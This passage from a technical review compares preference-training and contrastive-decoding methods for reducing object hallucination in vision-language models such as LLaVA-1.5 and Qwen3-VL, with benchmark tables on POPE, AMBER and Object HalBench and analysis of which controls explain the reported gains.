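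The training also resembles the test, because the detector recognises COCO's categories and the word list comes from CHAIR. At β = 0.2, the share of responses with an invented object fell by 82% on Object HalBench and by 72% on CHAIR's COCO test, but by only 58% on AMBER, which covers many more kinds of object. The AMBER figure is the best guide to how well the training carries over. LLaVA-1.5 improved on some general tests and got worse on others. A newer model, LLaVA-MORE, lost more. Its score on the perception part of MME, for example, fell from 1,532 to 1,413.

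Lu and colleagues had the model supply the errors too. Their method, APASI, takes one of the model's descriptions as the preferred response and replaces about a fifth of its sentences to make the rejected one. For each replacement, the program picks an absent object that often appears with the objects in the description, begins a sentence about it, and has the model finish the sentence without the picture. Later sentences are more likely to be replaced. The rejected response thus imitates known features of real hallucinations, which tend to mention objects that often appear with those already described, rely on the text rather than the picture, and come late in the description.

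The rejected response should contain more errors than the preferred one, which may also contain some. APASI lowered the share of invented objects on AMBER from 7.8% to 6.0% with 23,000 descriptions, and to 3.5% with 130,000. It didn't require anyone to check claims, but it needed many more examples than SENTINEL.

### Text the model would hardly ever write

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, give a theoretical reason for using the model's own text. DPO's optimal model multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends on the response's reward, so a response that starts at zero probability stays there, however good it is. They call a response on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds some small threshold.

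A reward advantage of 1 at β = 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. That makes a sentence the model writes one time in a thousand very likely, but a sentence with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would still almost never appear.

Something similar happens during training. Suppose an update raises the probability of a preferred response from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ and leaves that of the rejected one unchanged. The preferred response's log-probability rises by 46, so with β = 0.1 the factor that scales further updates drops from 0.5 to 0.01. Learning from this pair almost stops, even though the model would still never write the preferred response.

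Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *P2-DPO* that the implicit reward of a preferred response goes to infinity as its reference probability approaches zero, so the gradient vanishes. This can't be right at the start of training, when the model is a copy of its reference. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1 for every response, so the factor that scales the gradient is 0.5 however rare the text is.

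It is also unclear where to set the threshold, because any particular description of 60 tokens is improbable, including those the model wrote itself. If each token had a probability of 70%, the whole text would have a probability of about 5 in 10 billion. The number of unlikely tokens in a response is probably what matters. Changing "knife" to "sponge" introduces one, and "sponge" may have been the second most likely token anyway. A paragraph in GPT-4's style can contain dozens of unlikely tokens.

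Yang and colleagues sort earlier methods by who wrote the training responses. HALVA and POVID insert errors that the model might never make, so training does little to reduce its actual errors. RLHF-V and HA-DPO start from the model's real errors, but a person or GPT-4 writes the corrections. In RLAIF-V, the model writes both responses in each pair. If both contain the same invented object, as they may, comparing them doesn't train the model to leave it out.

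Their own method, OPA-DPO, tries to keep the expert's corrections while making them easier to learn:

1. The model responds to a set of prompts.
2. GPT-4V grades each sentence and changes as little as possible to correct the wrong ones.
3. The model learns to imitate the corrected responses and the dataset's reference answers.
4. DPO starts from this retrained model, which also serves as the new reference. The corrected and reference answers are the preferred responses, and the original ones are rejected.

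After the third step, the corrections are no longer improbable under the reference model. The DPO step also gives more weight to sentences with worse errors and includes an image comparison based on mDPO.

To test the idea, Yang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the same 4,800 examples with and without the imitation step, and the model trained with it did clearly better. This supports the method more than the theory, because imitating corrected descriptions could reduce hallucination by itself. With the 7-billion-parameter model, they report a hallucination rate on AMBER that is 13.26% lower in relative terms, or about two percentage points, than that of the best earlier method, which used 16,000 examples.

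In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, Nam and Jeong (2026) compared most of these methods with their own, ViPSy, on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The two hallucination columns give the percentage of responses that contain a hallucination.

| Method | Who wrote the preferred response | Who wrote the rejected response | Object HalBench | AMBER Hal | HallusionBench accuracy |
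|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 51.3 | 36.8 | 46.8 |
| HALVA | Gemini | Gemini | 41.3 | 33.3 | 48.8 |
| HA-DPO | GPT-4 | GPT-4, from the model's text | 39.0 | 30.9 | 48.1 |
| POVID | LLaVA's training data | GPT-4V | 31.6 | 28.7 | 46.5 |
| RLAIF-V | The model | The model | 8.6 | 15.8 | 35.1 |
| OPA-DPO | GPT-4V and reference answers, imitated first | The model | 8.6 | 13.7 | 47.9 |
| SENTINEL | The model | The model | 5.3 | 13.6 | 47.6 |
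| ViPSy | The model, with hints | The model, with hints | 4.0 | 9.6 | 48.1 |

Every method with a rate below 20% on AMBER either uses the model's own text or first makes the outside text familiar to the model. But the methods also differ in age, amount of data and quality of the judge, and the table doesn't include coverage.

Two other results suggest that outside text does less harm than the theory implies. When Peng and colleagues trained on GPT-4's rewrites of SENTINEL's 8,600 pairs, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose only from 4.3% to 4.8%, and F1 on AMBER's questions fell from 79.3% to 78.0%. HSA-DPO trains on another AI model's corrections without an imitation step. In Nam and Jeong's results for the 13-billion-parameter model, its hallucination rate on AMBER was 12.2%, close to SENTINEL's 11.9%, although OPA-DPO reached 9.4%.

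I would conclude only from these numbers that correcting errors the model actually makes helps, and that the wording of the correction matters less.

ViPSy also addresses a weakness of self-written pairs. If the model overlooks the sponge in every sample, no judge can choose a description that mentions it. ViPSy has the model caption a picture several times and gives the captions to an image generator. A much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, compares each generated picture with the original and lists the objects that appear in both. The smaller model gets this list as a hint when it writes its candidate descriptions, and the larger model picks the best and worst. DPO then trains the smaller model on that pair without the hint. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge.

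*P2-DPO* draws on contrastive decoding instead. For one type of pair, the model generates the rejected response from a noisy image and the preferred one using VCD's formula. Favero and colleagues had used M3ID's captions in much the same way in 2024.

### Which pairs to learn from

Some preference pairs are too easy to teach the model much. If the rejected response mentions an elephant in a kitchen, for example, the model can tell the two responses apart without looking closely at the image. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) divided preference pairs into four groups by estimated difficulty and tracked their implicit rewards during training. The reward gap between preferred and rejected responses grew quickly for easy pairs and stayed smaller for hard ones.

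They estimate difficulty without training anything. CLIP measures how much better the preferred response matches the picture than the rejected one does. LLaVA-1.5 provides the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. The researchers convert both differences to a scale from 0 (hardest) to 1 (easiest) and average them, with more weight on whichever model more often recognises the preferred response. Each pair then gets its own β:

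β for the pair = 0.2 × (1 + ease)

β ranges from 0.2 for the hardest pairs to 0.4 for the easiest. Easy pairs get the larger value because it makes their updates shrink sooner as the gap between the two responses grows. The strength of an update is β × σ(−β × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability. At a gap of zero, the strength is 0.10 for the hardest pairs and 0.20 for the easiest. At a gap of 10, it is 0.024 and 0.007. Easy pairs therefore have more influence at the very start of training and much less later on.

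Both measures of difficulty are crude. CLIP processes only the beginning of a long response, but invented objects tend to come near the end. LLaVA's log-probabilities are sums over tokens, so a pair can look hard just because the preferred response is longer.

The team trained on 180,000 pairs from an earlier project, BPO. The rejected responses in these pairs contain errors that come either from a language model or from answers given with a weakened image. The table shows results in percent. GQA is a general test of visual question answering.

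| Model and training | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 7.8 | 36.4 | 51.0 | 62.0 |
| DPO | 5.5 | 35.7 | 58.4 | 45.3 |
| DA-DPO | 4.3 | 28.0 | 57.4 | 59.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 7.1 | 33.9 | 52.4 | 63.0 |
| DPO | 6.6 | 45.7 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| DA-DPO | 5.1 | 32.2 | 59.0 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | 8.4 | 70.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 |
| DPO | 7.7 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 55.0 |
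| DA-DPO | 7.0 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 59.2 |

On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, ordinary DPO barely changed the share of descriptions containing an invented object, while DA-DPO lowered it to 28.0%. After DA-DPO training, the descriptions also covered more real objects than before. However, DPO lowered this model's GQA score by nearly 17 points, an unusually large drop, so part of DA-DPO's advantage comes from avoiding that damage. The 13-billion-parameter version's share of descriptions with invented objects ended only slightly below where it started.

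A simpler possible explanation for DA-DPO's advantage is its higher average β. DPO used a β of 0.2 for every pair, while DA-DPO's average is about 0.3, which ties the model more closely to its reference. Running ordinary DPO at 0.3 would test this. DA-DPO also beat DPO with two other datasets, lowering the AMBER rate from 34.5% to 29.7% and from 33.7% to 27.6%, but the same difference in β applies there.

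Qiu and colleagues also trained separate models on each quarter of the data, and the results only partly support the idea that hard pairs teach more:

| Training pairs | CLIP's ranking: Object HalBench | CLIP's ranking: AMBER Hal | LLaVA's ranking: Object HalBench | LLaVA's ranking: AMBER Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest quarter | 41.3 | 37.6 | 46.7 | 35.4 |
| Next quarter | 43.0 | 37.5 | 42.3 | 32.3 |
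| Next quarter | 51.0 | 37.9 | 48.3 | 30.5 |
| Easiest quarter | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.3 | 32.4 |

With CLIP's ranking, harder pairs clearly helped on Object HalBench but made little difference on AMBER. With LLaVA's ranking, the hardest quarter gave the worst results on AMBER. The team suspects that the hardest pairs include mislabelled ones, in which the rejected answer is correct. Removing the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the pairs improved DPO's result on GQA but lowered accuracy on SEED-Bench, another general test, from 57.7% to between 50.3% and 52.2%.

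### Credit for single words

*SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined finer penalties with training on the model's own text, and dropped preference pairs. The model writes eight descriptions of each picture, and a program scores them against the picture's object labels. Reinforcement learning then makes descriptions with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Normally, every word in a description gets the same reward or penalty, so training on a low-scoring description that correctly mentions a sponge also makes "sponge" less likely.

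SARGO avoids this by running the model on the same text twice, once normally and once with the object labels and human captions in the input. The ratio of a token's two probabilities shows how well the extra evidence supports it:

support(w) = p(w with labels and captions) / p(w without them)

Suppose the evidence multiplies the probability of "sponge" by 1.5 and divides that of "knife" by 3. SARGO takes the logarithms of these ratios and subtracts their average over the description. If these were the only two tokens, "sponge" would get a weight of 2.1 and "knife" 0.5 in a rewarded description. In a penalised description the weights swap, so most of the penalty falls on "knife". SARGO applies these weights only when a description's total score and its hallucination score point in the same direction.

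The score also includes coverage, so a description loses credit if it names fewer real objects than the original model did for the same picture, and gains some if it names more. This removes the incentive in CHAIR-DPO's rule to say as little as possible.

Li and colleagues tested SARGO on newer models than most of this research uses. These are the AMBER results for Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters. GRPO, the ordinary form of the reinforcement learning, uses the same score as SARGO but weights all words equally.

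| Training | CHAIR | Hal | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 60.8 | 74.2 |
| mDPO | 6.4 | 44.1 | 68.8 |
| OPA-DPO | 5.9 | 38.5 | 66.6 |
| SymMPO | 6.0 | 36.5 | 66.9 |
| GRPO | 7.2 | 46.4 | 71.5 |
| SARGO | 3.9 | 36.7 | 76.2 |

OPA-DPO's training still works on a 2025 model, but it lowered coverage by nearly eight points. SARGO reached a similar rate of flawed descriptions while naming slightly more real objects than the original model. The comparison with GRPO is the most informative, because both methods use the same score and differ only in how they distribute credit. Coverage fell under GRPO even though the score rewarded it, while SARGO's word-level weights preserved it and nearly halved the share of invented objects. SARGO needs object labels and captions for every training picture, and the team took these from 10,000 images in COCO-Stuff, an extended version of COCO's annotations.

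## 2025 to 2026: controlled tests of contrastive decoding

Unlike SARGO's comparison with GRPO, most early papers on contrastive decoding changed more than one thing at once. VCD's main tests, for instance, used both the subtraction and the plausibility constraint, while the baseline used neither. From April 2025, several groups tested the parts separately, or replaced one of them with something that could not improve the model's vision.

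### A push towards "yes"

Yin and colleagues first removed the randomness by using greedy decoding. They ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on POPE with and without contrast, and also recorded its answers when it had only the noisy picture. The figures are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and the yes rate, given that half the questions concern absent objects.

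| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | Yes rate | "Yes" for present objects | "Yes" for absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| COCO, random | Noisy picture only | 76.7 | 28.2 | 54.9 | 1.5 |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |
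| GQA, adversarial | Noisy picture only | 71.5 | 41.3 | 62.8 | 19.8 |

On the random COCO questions, the model answers "yes" too rarely, so making it say "yes" more often raises its accuracy. On the adversarial GQA questions, it already answers "yes" slightly too often, and the same change lowers its accuracy by 2.9 points. With VCD, it says that more than a third of the absent objects are present. SID has a similar but smaller effect, raising accuracy from 87.1% to 87.9% on the COCO questions and lowering it from 80.9% to 79.9% on the GQA questions.

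In the rows for the noisy picture, the model said "yes" to slightly fewer absent objects than it did with the clean picture, and it missed many more real ones. VCD requires the model to hallucinate more with the noisy picture, but here the noise made it lean towards "no". Subtracting the noisy run's output therefore pushes the final answers towards "yes".

One of the team's examples shows the same thing with a count. When asked how many uncut fruits were in a picture, LLaVA-1.5 answered four, which the team classes as a hallucination. After 100, 300 and 500 steps of noise, it answered three, two and none. The noise hid fruit without making the model hallucinate more, and with VCD the model still answered four.

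### Sham methods

If the gains on POPE come from pushing the model towards "yes", cruder ways of doing this should also raise accuracy. Yin and colleagues tried adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the question and, separately, changing the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. Neither method gives the model new information about the picture. The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding, in percent.

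| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 (7B), COCO random | LLaVA-1.5 (13B), COCO random | LLaVA-1.5 (7B), COCO adversarial | LLaVA-1.5 (7B), GQA adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1 | 86.7 | 83.6 | 80.9 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 89.2 | 81.9 | 78.0 |
| SID | 87.9 | 87.2 | 82.3 | 79.9 |
| Added instruction | 87.6 | 90.2 | 83.7 | 80.5 |
| Close calls become "yes" | 89.6 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 76.4 |

On the random COCO questions, changing near-tied answers to "yes" beat VCD with both models. But it had a similar weakness, losing 4.5 points on the adversarial GQA questions, where the model did not need a shift toward "yes".

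The sham results show that a gain of one to three points on POPE is no evidence of better perception. They can't show alone that VCD leaves the model's perception unchanged, because two methods can get the same score in different ways.

### The constraint without the contrast

The plausibility constraint can raise accuracy by itself when answers are sampled. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Is there a cell phone in the image?" LLaVA-1.5 gave "yes" a probability of 8.8% and the correct answer, "no", 91.2%. Plain sampling gets this wrong about one time in eleven. With ρ at 0.1, a token must have at least a tenth of the top token's probability, here 9.12%, to remain a candidate. This excludes "yes", so the model always answers "no", as it would with greedy decoding.

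The team measured the effect by sampling with the constraint alone. The first three columns of results below come from sampling, and the last comes from the greedy runs. All values are percentage accuracies for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

| Questions | Plain sampling | Constraint only | VCD | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 83.6 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| COCO, adversarial | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 83.6 |
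| A-OKVQA, adversarial | 74.8 | 76.1 | 74.8 | 78.8 |
| GQA, random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| GQA, adversarial | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 80.9 |

Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all of VCD's gain under sampling to the constraint. That holds for the adversarial questions, where the constraint alone did as well as VCD or better. On the random COCO questions, the constraint accounts for only 1.8 points of the 4.2-point gain, and the push towards "yes" probably explains most of the rest. The constraint is also much looser than greedy decoding, because at ρ = 0.1 a wrong answer with a probability of 20% can still be sampled. Greedy decoding without VCD beat sampled VCD on every set in the table except the random COCO questions.

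Contrastive decoding worsened results on the other benchmarks, where it had no bias to correct. With greedy decoding, VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on the perception part of MME from 1,475 to 1,390 and raised the share of captions with an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%. SID lowered the score to 1,396 and raised the share to 24.9%.

### Following the answer through the layers

A method could raise the overall yes rate without pushing the model toward yes on the questions where it is about to affirm an absent object. In July 2026, Bendre and colleagues looked for this selectivity inside LLaVA-1.5, using 9,000 POPE questions about COCO pictures.

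They used a technique called the logit lens, which takes the model's internal state after each layer and passes it through the final step that normally turns the last state into word scores. This gives a provisional answer at every depth:

margin = z(yes) − z(no)

They computed the margin once for the normal run and once for the contrast branch. The difference between the two is the shift, which contrastive decoding multiplies by α and adds to the final margin. A positive shift favours "yes".

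With VCD, the shift was close to zero for the first twelve layers, and by then the model had already formed its answer. The shift peaked at 17.9 after layer 19, and the remaining layers cancelled most of it, leaving 3.3. Bendre and colleagues point out that this late timing proves little, because a late shift still reaches the output and could still be in the right direction.

Their main test measures how selectively the contrast acts against false "yes" answers. They took the questions to which the model had answered "yes", 3,453 about present objects and 257 about absent ones, and ranked them by how strongly the contrast pushed the answer away from "yes". The selectivity score is the probability that a randomly chosen false "yes" ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. It is 1 if every false "yes" ranks above every correct one, and 0.5 if the strength of the push is unrelated to whether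 the answer is correct.

| Method | Selectivity | Average shift on false "yes" | Average shift on correct "yes" | False "yes" answers pushed further towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's score is indistinguishable from chance. The test would have detected even a weak tendency to target false answers, because a shift built to target them scored 0.89, and VCD's average shift was 24 times the size of the smallest targeted shift the team could detect.

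ICD and SID did better than chance but corrected few answers. ICD's shifts are very small compared with the model's typical margin of 3.16. SID pushes most false answers towards "yes" as well, but less strongly than the correct ones.

Bendre and colleagues also stress that whether an answer was false explained less than 3% of the variation in any method's shifts. This figure understates the relationship because only 7% of the answers were false, and a group that small can't account for much of the total variation even if it differs clearly from the rest.

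The next control replaced the contrast with a constant added to the margin of every question. The best value, 0.84, amounts to answering "yes" whenever "yes" has more than about 30% of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, 85.0% for VCD and ICD, and 85.9% for SID.

The team chose the constant using the same 9,000 questions they tested it on, which matters little when there is only one number to set. A more serious objection is that they didn't adjust the contrastive methods in the same way. SID might do better with its own constant to offset its push towards "yes".

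Another version of the test partly addresses this objection. The team replaced each method's shifts with their average, which keeps the overall push but removes all differences between questions. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.5% for VCD and from 85.9% to 86.4% for SID, and fell by 0.1 points for ICD. On this benchmark, then, varying the shifts from one picture to the next made VCD and SID slightly less accurate.

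### Captions and random noise

Yes/no tests are easy to criticize this way because one number can change the score, so Bendre and colleagues also tested descriptions of 500 COCO pictures by LLaVA-1.5 and two newer models. The table shows the percentage of descriptions with an invented object. VCD and SID used sampling and ρ = 0.1.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | InternVL3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
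| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best throughout. With Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the constraint alone did almost as well, and adding either kind of contrast removed much or nearly all of the improvement. The exception was SID with LLaVA-1.5, which beat the constraint alone by 1.6 points, a difference of eight descriptions.

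Other measurements support the greedy-decoding figure for LLaVA-1.5. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) reports 47.9% for long descriptions and 21.3% with the shortest length limit it tested. Description length probably also explains why Yin and colleagues' rates are so much lower than those in the table.

The table compares contrastive decoding with sampling against greedy decoding without contrast, so it doesn't show the effect of combining contrast with greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues tested that combination on LLaVA-1.5 and found that contrast increased the errors. HALC's and RVCD's developers had found the same for VCD when they tested it as a rival method.

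Bendre and colleagues attribute the constraint's benefit to its pull towards greedy decoding. For descriptions, that pull is weak at the usual setting of ρ = 0.1. They measured the overlap between the sets of word pieces in LLaVA-1.5's sampled and greedy answers, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was 0.34 without the constraint, 0.41 with ρ = 0.1 and 0.97 with ρ = 1. At 0.1, the constraint probably helps mostly by removing very unlikely words, any of which could lead to errors later in the description.

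The last control kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with random numbers drawn from a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the real adjustments. With VCD's mean and spread, 51.4% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. With SID's mean and spread, the share was 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID itself.

The paper describes one random draw per generated word. If every candidate word receives the same draw, the draw cancels out and the control is another run of constraint-only sampling. Either way, real VCD did worse than a substitute that contained no information about the picture. In both this control and the previous table, any benefit from SID in LLaVA-1.5's captions is too small to detect with 500 pictures.

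### Rival object names

*CONCOR*, published in November 2026, isolates the contrast in a different way. Chen and colleagues wrote a multiple-choice question for each of 2,000 COCO pictures, with one object that is in the picture and four that are not. Of the four absent objects, one often appears with something in the picture, one suits the scene as a whole, one is out of place, and one is random. For a picture with a backpack, a book, a phone and a knife, the options were a backpack, a person, a dining table, a zebra and a sink. The model answers with a letter from A to E.

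This removes several complications. The model has no "yes" to favour and no earlier text to influence its answer, and the team reads the scores before the plausibility constraint removes any candidates. They ask each question five times so that every object appears once in each of the five positions.

The main measure is the contrastive grounding margin. With fall(w) again standing for the drop in a word's logit in the contrast branch, the margin for a real object and an invented one is

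contrastive grounding margin = fall(real) − fall(invented)

This margin determined the choice between "fork" and "knife" in the earlier example. A positive margin means contrast helps the real object. For a whole question, the team averages the margin over the four absent objects.

The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Without contrast, its accuracy was 71.1%. The last two columns count pictures, out of 2,000.

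| Method | Average margin | Questions with a positive margin | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 62 | 100 |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 135 | 8 |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 288 | 81 |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 255 | 15 |

VCD again performs poorly, favoring the absent objects more often than the real one. The other methods mostly favor the real object. SID fixes the most errors but also introduces many, while ICD makes small adjustments that are rarely harmful.

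The ranking by average margin, with AvisC first and VCD last, stayed the same when the team used images from two other datasets, changed how it chose the absent objects, or deleted up to a fifth of COCO's labels to imitate incomplete annotation.

### Why more contrast helps some methods and harms others

Contrastive decoding adds α times the margin to the real object's lead over its rival, so a larger α strengthens every adjustment without changing its direction. If the real object trails by 1 and the margin is 0.4, it still trails by 0.6 at α = 1 but leads by 0.2 at α = 3. If it leads by 3 and the margin is −2.3, it still leads by 0.7 at α = 1 but trails by 3.9 at α = 3. Raising α therefore helps a method whose adjustments are small but reliable, and can hurt one whose adjustments are large and sometimes misdirected.

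When Chen and colleagues raised α from 1 to 3, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 83.2% for ICD and from 83.1% to 87.2% for AvisC. Accuracy fell from 69.2% to 63.3% for VCD and from 81.5% to 77.2% for SID, whose margin was negative on a quarter of the questions.

Even a reliable direction is specific to a particular combination of method and model. With the 7-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, ICD's margin was positive on 42.4% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 47.2% to 41.7%. With the 13-billion version, the margin was positive on 5.6%, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

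The difference may arise because the misleading instruction in these InstructBLIP tests went only to the component that extracts information from the picture. SID and AvisC improved both InstructBLIP models, AvisC by up to 24 points.

The accuracy figures can improve even when the ranking of the candidate answers stays the same, a weakness the margins don't share. Chen and colleagues sampled the answers, and counted a picture as correct if at least three of its five versions were answered correctly. If the contrast branch has no preference among the five letters, its logits are all equal. At α = 1 the formula then doubles every difference between the normal run's logits, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. If the right answer's logit is 1 higher than that of its only serious rival, its probability rises from 73% to 88%.

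AvisC could work partly this way, since its contrast branch has lost most of the image. A positive margin wouldn't show that it does, because doubling also produces one whenever the model already scores the real object higher than the average of the four others.

The POPE results give some reason to suspect that part of AvisC's lead comes from reduced randomness. With sampling, AvisC raised LLaVA-1.5's rate of "yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% for present objects and lowered it from 8.1% to 7.0% for absent ones. Chen and colleagues present this as genuine suppression of hallucination, in contrast to SID and VCD, which raised both rates. But in Bendre and colleagues' test, also on 9,000 COCO questions, the same model with greedy decoding and no contrastive method answered "yes" for 76.7% of present objects and 5.7% of absent ones, which is better on both counts. Greedy answers to the five-option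 questions would show how much of AvisC's lead comes from correction and how much from reduced randomness.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Bendre and colleagues conclude that contrast carries no useful signal about hallucination, while Chen and colleagues find that three of the four methods usually favour the real object. Much of the disagreement arises because they asked different questions.

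In POPE, the choice is between "yes" and "no". SID moved the margin towards "yes" by an average of 3.11 when the object was present and 1.61 when it was absent, and the shift for absent objects makes false claims more likely. When the choice is between two object names, a push that both receive cancels out and only the difference matters. The difference between the two POPE shifts is 1.5 in favour of the real object. SID's average contrastive grounding margin was 1.28. The two numbers measure different things, but both indicate that SID's contrast contains some information about which objects are present, and that a shared push towards "yes" outweighs it in POPE.

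Bendre and colleagues' captioning data support this reading. They recorded how much the contrast raised or lowered the score of each object word the model wrote. Each cell gives the average change for real objects, then for invented ones.

| Model | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.21 / 0.45 | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.34 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.18 | 1.21 / 0.66 |
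| InternVL3 | 0.33 / 0.80 | 0.14 / 0.32 | 2.87 / 2.46 |

The team emphasises that every method raised invented words more often than it lowered them. But when real and invented words compete, only the difference between how much each group is raised matters. SID raised real objects more than invented ones with all three models, and VCD did the opposite. Both results are consistent with CONCOR's. ICD's results are not, because it slightly favoured invented words with LLaVA-1.5, whereas CONCOR found a small but very consistent advantage for real objects.

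The words the model wrote are a biased sample, because a large upward adjustment makes a word more likely to be written. The team therefore also averaged the adjustments over all object words among the top ten candidates. SID still favoured real objects with every model, and with LLaVA-1.5 it raised them by 0.51 and lowered invented ones by 0.19. VCD's averages for real and invented objects differed by less than 0.1 with every model.

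Yet this advantage barely carries over to finished captions. SID did worse than greedy decoding with all three models, and worse than the constraint alone with Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. AvisC was the best method in the five-option test, but in Chen and colleagues' test on AMBER, 48.0% of LLaVA-1.5's sampled descriptions contained an invented object with AvisC, compared with 46.4% without contrast. The rate was 46.4% with VCD, 40.2% with ICD and 39.0% with SID. Even SID's rate is above the 36.4% in AMBER's original table for the same model.

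A model writes a description one token at a time, and contrastive decoding affects every choice. Chen and colleagues fixed the beginning of each description and let the model continue without contrast. The hallucination rate was 21.3% after beginnings written with ordinary decoding, about 22.5% after those written with VCD, ICD or SID, and 23.3% after those written with AvisC. The differences are small, but they suggest that text written with contrastive decoding makes later mistakes more likely.

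The team suspects that descriptive words, which all the methods used more often, lead the model to invent objects. To test this, they inserted either neutral filler or filler about bright colours and rich detail into 120 descriptions. The share of continuations with an invented object was 20.0% after the neutral filler and 31.7% after the colourful filler. But the continuations after the colourful filler also mentioned more objects, 195 instead of 135, and the share of mentions that were invented barely changed, from 23.7% to 24.1%. The colourful filler seems to have led the model to list more objects without making it less accurate about each one.

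### Contrast only where an error is likely

If contrast at every word does harm, a developer can apply it only to the words that need it. M3ID (2024) did this by skipping contrast when the model was confident in its choice. *CHASD* (2026) runs the contrast branch only when the top token's probability falls below a threshold, which also saves computation. *See Only When Needed* (2026) intervenes when the model's predictions are uncertain. Most of its benefit comes from changing the model's attention, and contrast adds a small amount. The paper acknowledges that this trigger misses hallucinations the model is confident about.

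Another option is to use the contrast itself to predict hallucinations. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared each word's log-probability with the image and with zeros in its place, and penalised only words that the image hardly supported. This difference scored 0.588 as a predictor of invented objects on 50 COCO pictures, measured on the same scale as Bendre and colleagues' selectivity.

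On POPE, their method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the random questions from 86.7% to 89.0%, but lowered it on the adversarial ones from 83.6% to 82.6%. The baseline was beam search, which keeps several partial answers and returns the most probable. The published precision and recall imply that the model answered "yes" to 17% of the adversarial questions about absent objects, up from 9%, so the bias towards "yes" had returned even though the method penalises words selectively.

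In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small, separate network to recognise text that leads up to an invented object. They had each model describe 5,000 COCO pictures and used CHAIR to mark the invented objects. The network makes its predictions from how the model divides its attention among the image, the question and its own earlier words. During generation, contrastive decoding switches on when the predicted risk stays above a high threshold for several words, and switches off when the risk stays below a lower threshold.

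On held-out data, the detector caught 86% of the risky stretches in Qwen3-VL's descriptions and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. Contrast was active for about 70% of words, so the intervention is less selective than one might expect from these rates.

To test whether the timing mattered, Hu and colleagues also switched contrast on at random for 70% of words. Averaged over five contrastive methods and 100 pictures, 36.9% of these descriptions contained an invented object, about the same as with constant contrast (36.4%). With the detector, the figure was 32.4%, and the descriptions named more of the real objects. This comparison is the best evidence for the approach because it holds the amount of contrast fixed and changes only which words receive it.

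The main results compare constant contrast with contrast under HALMES on two models of about 8 billion parameters. The measure is the percentage of descriptions that include an invented object. Self-Aug is a recent method that adapts the contrast to the question.

| Decoding | Qwen3-VL, COCO | Qwen3-VL, AMBER | InternVL3.5, COCO | InternVL3.5, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 30.8 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 41.0 |
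| Nucleus sampling | 33.6 | 35.6 | 43.2 | 34.3 |
| VCD | 35.4 → 31.8 | 37.3 → 37.3 | 44.0 → 38.2 | 38.7 → 28.0 |
| M3ID | 35.8 → 30.0 | 34.7 → 37.3 | 37.8 → 35.6 | 38.0 → 34.7 |
| AvisC | 38.8 → 29.0 | 43.0 → 39.7 | 43.6 → 38.4 | 41.0 → 33.3 |
| SID | 37.4 → 31.8 | 40.3 → 40.0 | 41.4 → 37.8 | 37.3 → 32.7 |
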